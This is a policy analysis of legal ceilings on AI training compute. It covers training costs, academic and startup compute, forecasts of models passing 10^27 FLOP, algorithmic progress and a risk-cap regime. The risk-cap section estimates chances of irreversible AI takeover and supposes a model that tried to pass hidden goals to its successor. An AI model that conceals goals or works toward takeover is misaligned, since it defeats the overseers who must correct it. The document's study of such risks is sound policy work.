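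The public would learn much less from the 14 days. The Tech Trenches post argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell when the two weeks begin or end, or check which work the company exempts as safety research. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and outsiders can't verify either date. The post does argue that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

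Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," a passage thezvi quotes with approval. The law he proposes would apply to companies at or near the frontier. According to Diario TI, government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models and could block their training or deployment. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger safety rules in most areas.

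An inspector enforcing either delay would need a log of when each model was trained and which jobs the company used it for. Someone would also have to decide whether each job counted as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but would drop the exemption for safety research if companies abused it. It also suggests combining the delay with the published safety share. Companies could then use new models for safety research only if they published the work, so outsiders could judge whether it was safety research.

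### A limit on the risk itself

AI Futures Project considers all these measures substitutes for directly limiting the chance of a catastrophe. Its last and preferred option is a maximum level of risk. Several independent assessors would have the same access to each frontier company as its employees have. They would estimate how likely the company was to cause an irreversible disaster within a given period, and the government would combine their estimates into a weighted average. A company above the maximum would have to reduce its risk, by slowing down or in some other way.

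The permitted risk might be high. In the group's example, development at full speed would bring a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and this regime could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. The group calculates that three frontier companies could each be allowed an average risk of about 1% a month, for a combined risk of roughly 42% over a year and a half. It admits that this is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

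This option would catch dangers unrelated to the size of a run. Suppose a company found that one of its models had tried to pass its hidden goals on to its successor. A compute ceiling would let the company keep using that model, but under this option assessors could raise their estimate until the company withdrew it. A company could also earn permission to move faster by choosing a design ten times less efficient but easier to control. A compute ceiling would discourage that choice, because a less efficient design needs a larger run to reach the same capability.

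The assessors would see more of a company's work than a regulator who received only compute totals. The public might see only a percentage, unless the law also required the assessors to publish their reasons. Even experts with full access could disagree widely about it, since there has been no comparable disaster to check their methods against. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and might neglect safety research that would pay off only years later.

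AI Futures Project also worries about dishonest governments. An official who wanted to punish a company could influence the assessors, and it would be hard to prove the assessors were biased. A fixed share of compute, like a fixed ceiling, applies equally to every frontier company, and an auditor can show from the records whether one has broken it.

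## Would a high ceiling leave small developers and researchers alone?

Aguirre and Miotti both expected their ceilings to leave most people alone. The direct effect is easy to test, because a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP can stop only those who could otherwise afford one. The indirect effects are harder to measure. Small firms and researchers often depend on models that larger companies train, and most of the detailed proposals also impose duties that begin far below the ceiling.

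### The price of a training run

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised rate. The table uses both prices and assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Its costs include only the chips for the final run, not staff, failed attempts or earlier experiments.

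| Training compute, in FLOP | H100-hours | Rent at $2.74 an hour | Rent at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $190,000 | $245,000 |
| 10^24 | 694,000 | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $190 million | $245 million |
| 10^27 | 694 million | $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion |

Even the lower price gives totals nearly three times as high as Heim and Koessler's estimates from 2024.

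A company with its own data centre probably pays less than the table's figures. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours and spent $490 million to train Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For a run of that size, the table's assumptions give 347 million hours and $950 million. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $2 an hour and chips that worked about 40% faster than the table assumes. At that price and speed, 10^27 FLOP would cost just under $1 billion.

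A newcomer might pay much more, because it is hard to rent so many chips for only a few months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that even 64 H100s were hard to find early in the year, and that half the providers the firm asked had sold out. Large clusters mostly go to AI developers on contracts of four or five years. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, and renting those for a full year at the March contract price of $2.35 an hour would cost about $600 million, three times the figure in the table. The newcomer would also have to hire staff. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

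Frontier developers can afford these sums. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $1.9 billion is less than three weeks of its spending. But in all of 2023, it spent only $433 million. If a firm grows as Anthropic did, a ceiling that is far out of its reach when the law passes can affect it three years later.

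### What universities have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students. Respondents could typically use between one and eight chips for days at a time, and the better equipped could keep them for weeks. About 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not combine several machines for one job. Only 17% did any pretraining, and their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

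On a generous assumption, a researcher might have eight Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, for four weeks. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/400,000 of a 10^27 ceiling. Reaching the ceiling would take them about 32,000 years. Better software makes little difference. Khandelwal and colleagues found settings that would let four A100s train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days instead of 41, but that run takes less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

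The survey was small, and its organisers recruited people through social media and word of mouth, so the respondents may not be typical. But a larger survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research (2023)*, had similar results. About 62% of its 312 respondents, who were language-technology researchers in universities and companies, had fewer than eight chips. It found no evidence that the company researchers had significantly more than the academics, which suggests that few of the company researchers worked on frontier models. Researchers may have gained better equipment since then, but even a hundredfold improvement on the generous case would leave them about 4,000 times below the ceiling.

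The exceptions are shared national machines. One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey mentioned a plan to give Swiss universities 10,000 H100s to share. A single 100-day run on all of those chips would use 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's reporting threshold but only about 1/29 of the 10^27 ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, which could reach the ceiling in 17 days if OpenAI used it for nothing else.

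### What startups have trained

Twelve developers trained the 33 models that Epoch AI had found above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of them. The rest came from large technology companies, xAI, the oil company Aramco and three smaller startups: Inflection in the US, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 models had passed 10^25 FLOP.

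Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, but Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra now also have estimates above it. The table shows how far some smaller developers' models and some well-known open-weight models were from the ceiling.

| Model (developer) | Training compute, in FLOP | Times smaller than 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek), open-weight | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1,000 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba), open-weight | 7.9 × 10^24 | 127 |
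| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 48 |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta), open-weight | 3.8 × 10^25 | 26 |

So a ceiling of 10^27 would have stopped none of them. But the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold each year, and a startup that kept up that pace from GLM-4-Plus would reach the ceiling in about two years, if it could find one or two billion dollars.

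*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that no academic group, open-source group or startup could raise the money for a frontier run of around 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so regulating such runs means regulating the largest technology companies and their partners. The paper says runs of that size could be possible by 2030 with investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Its argument is less convincing for runs of 10^27 FLOP, because xAI, which had only recently entered the field, trained Grok 4 with half that much compute.

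### How many models would exceed the ceiling?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will exceed each size by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold each year and that developers would use 30–40% of it to train the models they release. They then divided this compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

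| Size | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Above 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

These are running totals of models, and one developer may train several. Developers in Epoch AI's list had trained an average of nearly three models each above 10^25. At that ratio, 27 models above 10^27 would come from about ten developers. A ceiling at that level might therefore hold back about ten companies by the end of 2028, instead of the one or two that are near it today.

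Kumar and Manning's method also reproduced the counts from 2020 to 2023, with every true figure falling inside their 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecasts, but it is weaker than it sounds because they used data from the same years to build the model.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a separate forecast, supports the same conclusion. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 in its middle scenario, about 10 in its low scenario and about 80 in its high one. By 2030, the range is 61 to 528. The low scenario assumes that investment levels off and that only about three models a year come close to the largest run. In the high scenario, a single cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models a year come close.

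Early signs favour the lower half of these ranges. By the outside estimates, no model had passed 10^27 FLOP when Astra came out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that a few organisations increasingly dominated the frontier. It also found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than the year before, whereas Epoch AI's middle scenario assumes the number grows by 18% a year. But companies now disclose less about their largest models, so the estimates could miss some runs above 10^27 FLOP.

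### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A regulator can also define a threshold relative to the largest run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator checks every three months how much compute was used to train the largest existing model, and developers have extra duties for any new model that took at least a tenth as much. They expect such a rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. A fixed reporting threshold would cover more models every year.

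This makes relative thresholds attractive for reporting, since a regulator could plan for a steady amount of work and the rule would stop covering small developers as the frontier advanced. But the number above the threshold stays level only because the largest run keeps growing. If a ceiling stopped that growth at 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the largest run would always be 10^26 FLOP. The relative threshold would become fixed, and more developers would cross it as chips improved.

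The ceiling could rise each year instead. A law might allow runs of up to twice the previous record each year, which would slow the growth of the largest runs from fivefold to twofold a year. Only the leading developers would come near such a limit. But it would only delay a run of 10^28 FLOP, and some supporters of a ceiling worry about what such a run might produce.

### Cheaper chips and higher rents

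The faster chips improve, the sooner smaller firms could reach a fixed ceiling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. If training costs fell in proportion, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $860 million in two years and $390 million in four. It would take nearly six years to fall to $190 million, the cost of a 10^26 run today.

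Academic groups would have to wait much longer. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at just under $200,000. At this rate, it would take about 23 years for the cost of a 10^27 FLOP training run to fall that low, which is too far ahead to extrapolate chip prices sensibly.

In 2026, however, chip rents rose. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and that those for the newer H200 and B200 had more than doubled. A small firm that rents its chips therefore got less computation for its money than a year earlier. Epoch AI's trend measures what buyers of new chips get, and even their gains came in bursts, with almost none until mid-2024.

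A legislature could keep the ceiling from affecting small firms by raising it in line with chip performance per dollar. If that performance improves by 49% a year, a run at the ceiling would always cost about $1.9 billion in today's money, but the ceiling would reach 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP after five years. A fixed ceiling protects better against very large runs, but it will eventually affect companies that nobody had in mind when the law passed.

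### Firms that build on other people's models

Most small developers never train a large model from scratch. They pay to use a frontier model, adapt an open-weight one, or train a small model on a larger one's outputs. Between 70% and 80% of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey used their chips for work such as tuning existing models, running them and training small ones. In the 2023 survey of language-technology researchers, 76% thought it would help if developers also released smaller versions of their large models.

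Users of paid models would keep what they have now, and it would probably keep getting cheaper, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But they would lose whatever a larger model could have done for them, which could matter even to researchers who never train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

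Developers of open-weight models would have a lot of room under the ceiling. Meta could release a model trained with 26 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B without exceeding 10^27 FLOP. Small firms could keep adapting such models, provided the law didn't treat an adapted version as a new large model.

Distillation is a harder case, because Aguirre's accounting rules would apply to small developers too. A PhD student with eight A100s who trained a small model on the outputs of two commercial models of 6 × 10^26 FLOP each would break the law, although the student's own chips did only two millionths of the total computation. The student also couldn't check the total, because the companies don't publish their compute.

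An exemption for small runs would solve this. An allowance of 10^23 FLOP for distillation, like the one for tuning in MIRI's draft, would cover any run costing less than about $190,000 in chip rental. Very few academics have that much to spend. Large companies could use the same exemption, but runs that small could probably produce only small models or slight changes to existing ones.

A ceiling might also free some chips for smaller customers, though probably not many. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses as much computation as 79,000 H100s perform in a year, or about 5% of OpenAI's capacity. If a ceiling prevented OpenAI from training on a run five times that size, the company could use the spare chips to serve its own customers or run more experiments. A limit on training also wouldn't reduce the growing use of AI for programming and for making images and videos, which SemiAnalysis says causes much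 of the chip shortage.

### Duties that begin below the ceiling

Small developers are more likely to be affected by the rules that come with a ceiling than by the ceiling itself. Aguirre's register would start at 10^25 FLOP. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and Aramco had all trained models with at least that much compute by mid-2025, and Swiss universities would reach it if they used their shared machine for one long run. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs $19 million at current prices and might cost $4 million in four years.

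His rule that clusters of about 1,000 H100s need remote permission could affect universities too. Khandelwal and colleagues' prices work out to about $30,000 per H100, so a university could buy such a cluster for about $30 million. Most academics use only a few chips, which they get from a shared institutional cluster. If that cluster needed permission to keep running, even a student using a single chip would depend on that permission. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would affect far more universities in this way.

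*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that compliance will cost a small fraction of what development costs, which is plausible for the largest runs. If registration, audits and legal advice cost $1 million per model, they would add about 0.05% to the price in the table for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but about 5% for a run of 10^25. The paper also suggests that governments could deny large numbers of advanced chips to companies that don't take part. A small developer that found compliance too expensive might then be denied those chips too.

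Raising the register's threshold to 10^26 would reduce this burden. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will be above 10^26 at the end of 2026, compared with 77 above 10^25. The regulator would see fewer models but would still see those nearest the ceiling.

Some duties could also reach firms that only modify a large model. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's rules might apply to companies that build software around a covered model before offering it to customers, which would raise the number of regulated models above their forecast. From its reading of the discussions in Europe, however, Epoch AI expects no separate duties for a tuned version unless the changes significantly alter the risk. A law with a ceiling could include the same rule.

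### Would a ceiling protect the leaders?

These figures only partly support The American Conservative's charge that limits on frontier AI would protect established companies. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training the largest models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year. If that continued from $1.9 billion, a newcomer would need about $23 billion to match the leader's largest run two years from now. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP and steadily improving chips, it would need about $860 million. A fixed ceiling would therefore make it cheaper to catch up with the leaders in size, as long as rents didn't keep rising.

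The newcomer still couldn't overtake the older companies in training compute the way xAI did. Training Grok-2 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok-3 took 15 times as much, so a US ceiling of 10^26 at the start of 2025 would have stopped xAI before any of the older companies.

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would treat everyone alike if it took effect while no model exceeded it. But passing a law can easily take a year. A leading company that anticipated the ceiling could train a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP before the deadline and then sell access to it for years, while the law prevented any newcomer from training one as large. Aguirre's initial pause would reduce this risk, and Miotti's treaty would remove the advantage by banning the use of larger models.

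## Does training compute still track what a model can do?

Being kept out of the largest training runs hurts a newcomer only if those runs still produce the best models. The case for a ceiling rests on the same assumption. Training methods also improve every year, so a capability that takes more than 10^27 FLOP today will take less later. This weakens the case for a ceiling, which depends on the capability continuing to need that much compute. How long the ceiling stays useful therefore depends on how fast training methods improve.

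### Evidence that larger runs produce better models

If methods and data stay the same, more compute makes a developer's models predictably better at guessing text. Their practical abilities usually improve too, but Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse. On some of these tasks, performance improved again in even larger models.

Meta provided a natural experiment in 2024, when it released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months. They ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta's methods probably changed little in that time. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses them to plot test performance against pretraining compute, and finds that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. The post assumes that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimates imply only about three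 times as much, in which case GPT-4.5 did better than the trend would predict.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 language models on a broad benchmark (a standard test) with each model's pretraining compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. For models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute would typically raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

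Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores, but it accounted for far more of the performance of the best models. Its share was 77% for the best model in the first year of the data and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last period. Between those periods, the compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient.

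This is good evidence for a ceiling at the very top but not for any limit lower down, where a single company can train two models that differ more than fortyfold in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues also think progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute stops growing, which is what supporters of a ceiling want. But their data end before GPT-5, and they count only pretraining compute.

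In such studies, it is also easy to credit size with gains that came from better methods, because newer models tend to be larger. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* notes that general capability is strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, which are the models a high ceiling is about.

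### The ranking, and where it breaks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and that the gap between the two determines the model's score. They find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The table lists some of their results alongside Epoch AI's compute estimates. Their results use a different scale from the published index.

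| Model | Estimated training compute, in FLOP | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.26 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 |
| o3 | less than about 6 × 10^25 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | probably less than 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.65 |

The first four models rank in the same order by compute and by capability. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are exceptions. The older o3 matched Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the compute, and GPT-5 beat every model above it in the table.

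Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how models are trained. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all the later stages. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which suddenly made it very worthwhile to add compute to the later stages. By a rough estimate, the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. A model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to tune might now cost $20 million to pretrain and the same $2 million to tune.

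OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments and training data, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at programming, so OpenAI chose a smaller model that it could finish sooner.

Other developers did much the same. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than about three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over that period, but the largest models weren't necessarily the best.

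A regulator who relied on the old trend would have greatly overestimated how much compute GPT-5 needed. Each GPT model had taken roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that a GPT-5 on that trend would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. A legislature that wanted to prevent a model as capable as GPT-5 might therefore have set its ceiling just below 10^27 FLOP, but OpenAI probably trained the real GPT-5 with less than a fifteenth of that amount.

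Some of this gain can't be repeated. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase the compute for these later stages tenfold every four months. If that compute started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months. From then on, each tenfold increase would require a much larger total run. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, as it has since done with GPT-6 Astra. Capability may therefore be tracking training compute more closely again at the frontier, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's ability came from the size of its training run.

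### Did pretraining reach a limit?

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) considered a more lasting break between training compute and capability. The "pretraining frontier" is his term for the level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been disappointed with their latest large runs, and some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Caputo argued that if companies turned to other methods, more of them could build frontier models, and a threshold such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP might miss the real source of new capabilities.

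Pretraining did not have to stop so soon for lack of text alone. Caputo quotes an estimate of 300 trillion tokens in the world and says that leading models used about 15 trillion. Training 20 times as many parameters on 20 times as much text would take 400 times as much compute. Starting from a model like Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, well above a ceiling of 10^27. Much of that text may be too poor to help. But OpenAI's perplexity figures show pretraining improving quickly again in 2026, so the pause that Caputo saw was probably temporary.

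His worry about other methods has held up better, particularly for inference compute, which doesn't count towards a training run. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it costs more to run, because it writes far more tokens to reach an answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes between inference while people use a model and inference during training. He argues that rapid growth in inference during use would undermine rules based on training compute, while the effects of more inference during training are harder to predict. A regulator can count the inference used in reinforcement learning as part of the training run, but cannot count the compute a customer will later use on a hard question, because nobody knows that amount when the model is trained.

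How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A MIRI researcher points to an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. At that price, the cost of inference would hardly deter an attacker. A critic replied that today's models are far from catastrophically dangerous, and that inference cost does matter for most economically useful work. The researcher's point matters more for a ceiling meant to prevent catastrophes.

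### Sara Hooker's objection

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some real problems but had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which was to select models for closer examination. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. They also thought better tuning was unlikely to let a model overtake others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute.

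Within a year of the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o3 and GPT-5 had matched or surpassed models trained with several times as much compute. This happened faster than Heim and Koessler expected, and it supports Hooker's warning about obsolescence. But the 2026 results from Mertens and colleagues, and OpenAI's return to very large training runs, are evidence against the stronger claim that compute is a poor guide to capability even at the frontier.

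### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ partly because researchers measure different things.

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to data from 2012 to 2023. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reasoning techniques that made GPT-5 possible. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

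The threefold estimate assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date, but they aren't. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's calculation that the true rate might therefore be up to nine times slower. The true rate could also be faster if the developers with the best methods also train the largest models.

Ho and colleagues arrived at sixfold from their capability scores. They assume that

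*C = k × ln(F) + b*

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The number k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Models trained in the same way share the same b, so the differences between them reveal k. The researchers had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each, and these gave an average k of 0.168. They could then calculate b for other models. Among the best models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

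*e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6*

This rate depends heavily on twelve models from one company. The second Llama generation alone would give fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 would give twentyfold. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the compute GPT-5 would have needed with older methods. GPT-5 scores 0.56 above GPT-4.5. With k at 0.168, achieving that gain from compute alone would take 28 times GPT-4.5's compute, or about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Even the Llama generation most favourable to scaling gives an estimate slightly above 10^27. By this estimate, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have prevented OpenAI from reaching GPT-5's level with older methods, but OpenAI reached it in 2025 with much less compute.

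The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the MIRI researcher published in December 2025. For each level of capability, the researcher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the researcher estimated 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

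The critic pointed out that results for individual levels ranged from almost no improvement (1.15-fold a year) to more than 19,000-fold, which suggests that the method isn't reliable. The critic also thought that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3, explained the high result, but withdrew that objection when the researcher removed both and the median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44. Newer models may still look better than they are, because developers train them with popular benchmarks in mind. But the critic and the researcher agreed that threefold was too low a figure for catching up.

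The newsletter essay on software progress gives a best guess of tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author admits that his answer could change from day to day, so a law would need a firmer estimate.

### What happens to a ceiling after two years

Suppose a capability takes 10^27 FLOP when a ceiling comes into force. The table shows what the same capability would take later. The last column uses the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 and ignores any fall in the price of chips.

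| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | Chip rental after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 (a ninth) | $210 million |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 (a 36th) | $53 million |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^24 (a 256th) | $7 million |

After two years at the slowest of these rates, only a well-funded company could afford the run. At the fastest, the run would need about as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 did, and many startups could pay for it.

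The 16-fold rate probably doesn't apply to a capability that the ceiling has kept anyone from reaching. Companies that catch up know that the goal is possible, may hear how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. This last method, called distillation, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. With a ceiling in force, there would be no lawful larger model to learn from. So the lower rates are the better guide for capabilities that are still out of reach, and the 16-fold rate describes how quickly others would copy whatever the leaders managed to train below the ceiling.

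Leading developers training at the ceiling would also keep improving their models. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gain about 0.55 capability units a year, and estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 if compute stayed fixed. On these estimates, a ceiling that stopped all growth in training compute would remove a little under half of the progress. They also relate their scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. This length doubles about every four months at 0.55 units a year, and would double about every seven and a half months at 0.3. The slower pace would be a real help to evaluators, but they would still face a much more capable model each year.

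### Would a ceiling slow the methods too?

These calculations assume that better methods help equally at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges that. In its experiments, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the design it replaced when trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the gap kept widening at that rate, the combined gain from the transformer and later improvements would exceed 20,000-fold at 10^23. Much of what looks like steady invention would then come from a few ideas that help more as runs get larger.

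The paper concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow improvements in methods. Developers would have less chance to discover ideas that work best at scale or to benefit from them. A ceiling would then last longer than the table suggests.

The evidence is thin, though. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. The 2024 study that produced the threefold estimate had looked for a similar effect and found it negligible. Epoch AI's essay also notes that models had recently improved during a year when training compute barely grew, and suggests that better data is a more plausible explanation. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate much of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on it, and a ceiling on training runs would do little to stop this.

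The ceiling also wouldn't affect most of a company's research. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Each experiment can use far less than 10^27 FLOP, although developers may have to test some ideas at full size to know whether they work.

### Lowering the ceiling over time

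As methods improve, a legislature could lower the ceiling at the same rate. If they improve sixfold a year, it would have to cut a ceiling of 10^27 to 2.8 × 10^25 within two years to keep the same capability out of reach.

That would give up the main advantage of a high ceiling, which is that it exempts almost everyone. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B both took more compute than that. Swiss universities could exceed it in 100 days with the 10,000 H100s they hoped to share.

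The legislature would also have to choose a rate. If it assumed threefold and the true rate was sixfold, the ceiling after two years would be four times too high. If it made the opposite mistake, the ceiling would be four times too low and would forbid runs that posed no new danger. With estimates that range from 1 to 50, an error of this size is quite likely.

Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold may not need to fall as fast as methods improve. Society might get better at defending itself, for example, so that a given capability does less harm. They want officials to consider changes at least every couple of months. A legislature would struggle to act that often, and leaving the changes to a regulator would give it considerable power. One alternative is to limit "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. But someone would still have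 to measure that gain for each developer, and it depends on methods that companies keep secret.

### Counting all the compute

The other response is to count the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models toward the ceiling, along with pretraining. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a law that counts only pretraining would let a company use 6 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and another 6 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. Counting both would make the run illegal, because the total is 1.2 × 10^27. The EU's AI Act already leans this way. Its recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data written by a model) in training compute.

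Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, partly because the later stages of training were small. That reason is now much weaker. They also pointed out that the known scaling laws applied only to pretraining. This still matters, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, or much less. A single total counts them equally, so companies would put their compute into whichever stage gained them the most.

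The main burden comes from developers tuning the same model repeatedly, an objection Heim and Koessler also raised. Developers would need to record everything they did to a model throughout its life, and customers who tuned it further might push it over the limit. Exempting small amounts of tuning would spare most of these customers. The extra records seem reasonable to ask of a frontier developer, which already has to plan its use of chips carefully. Deciding whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data is harder, and depends on what a regulator can trace.

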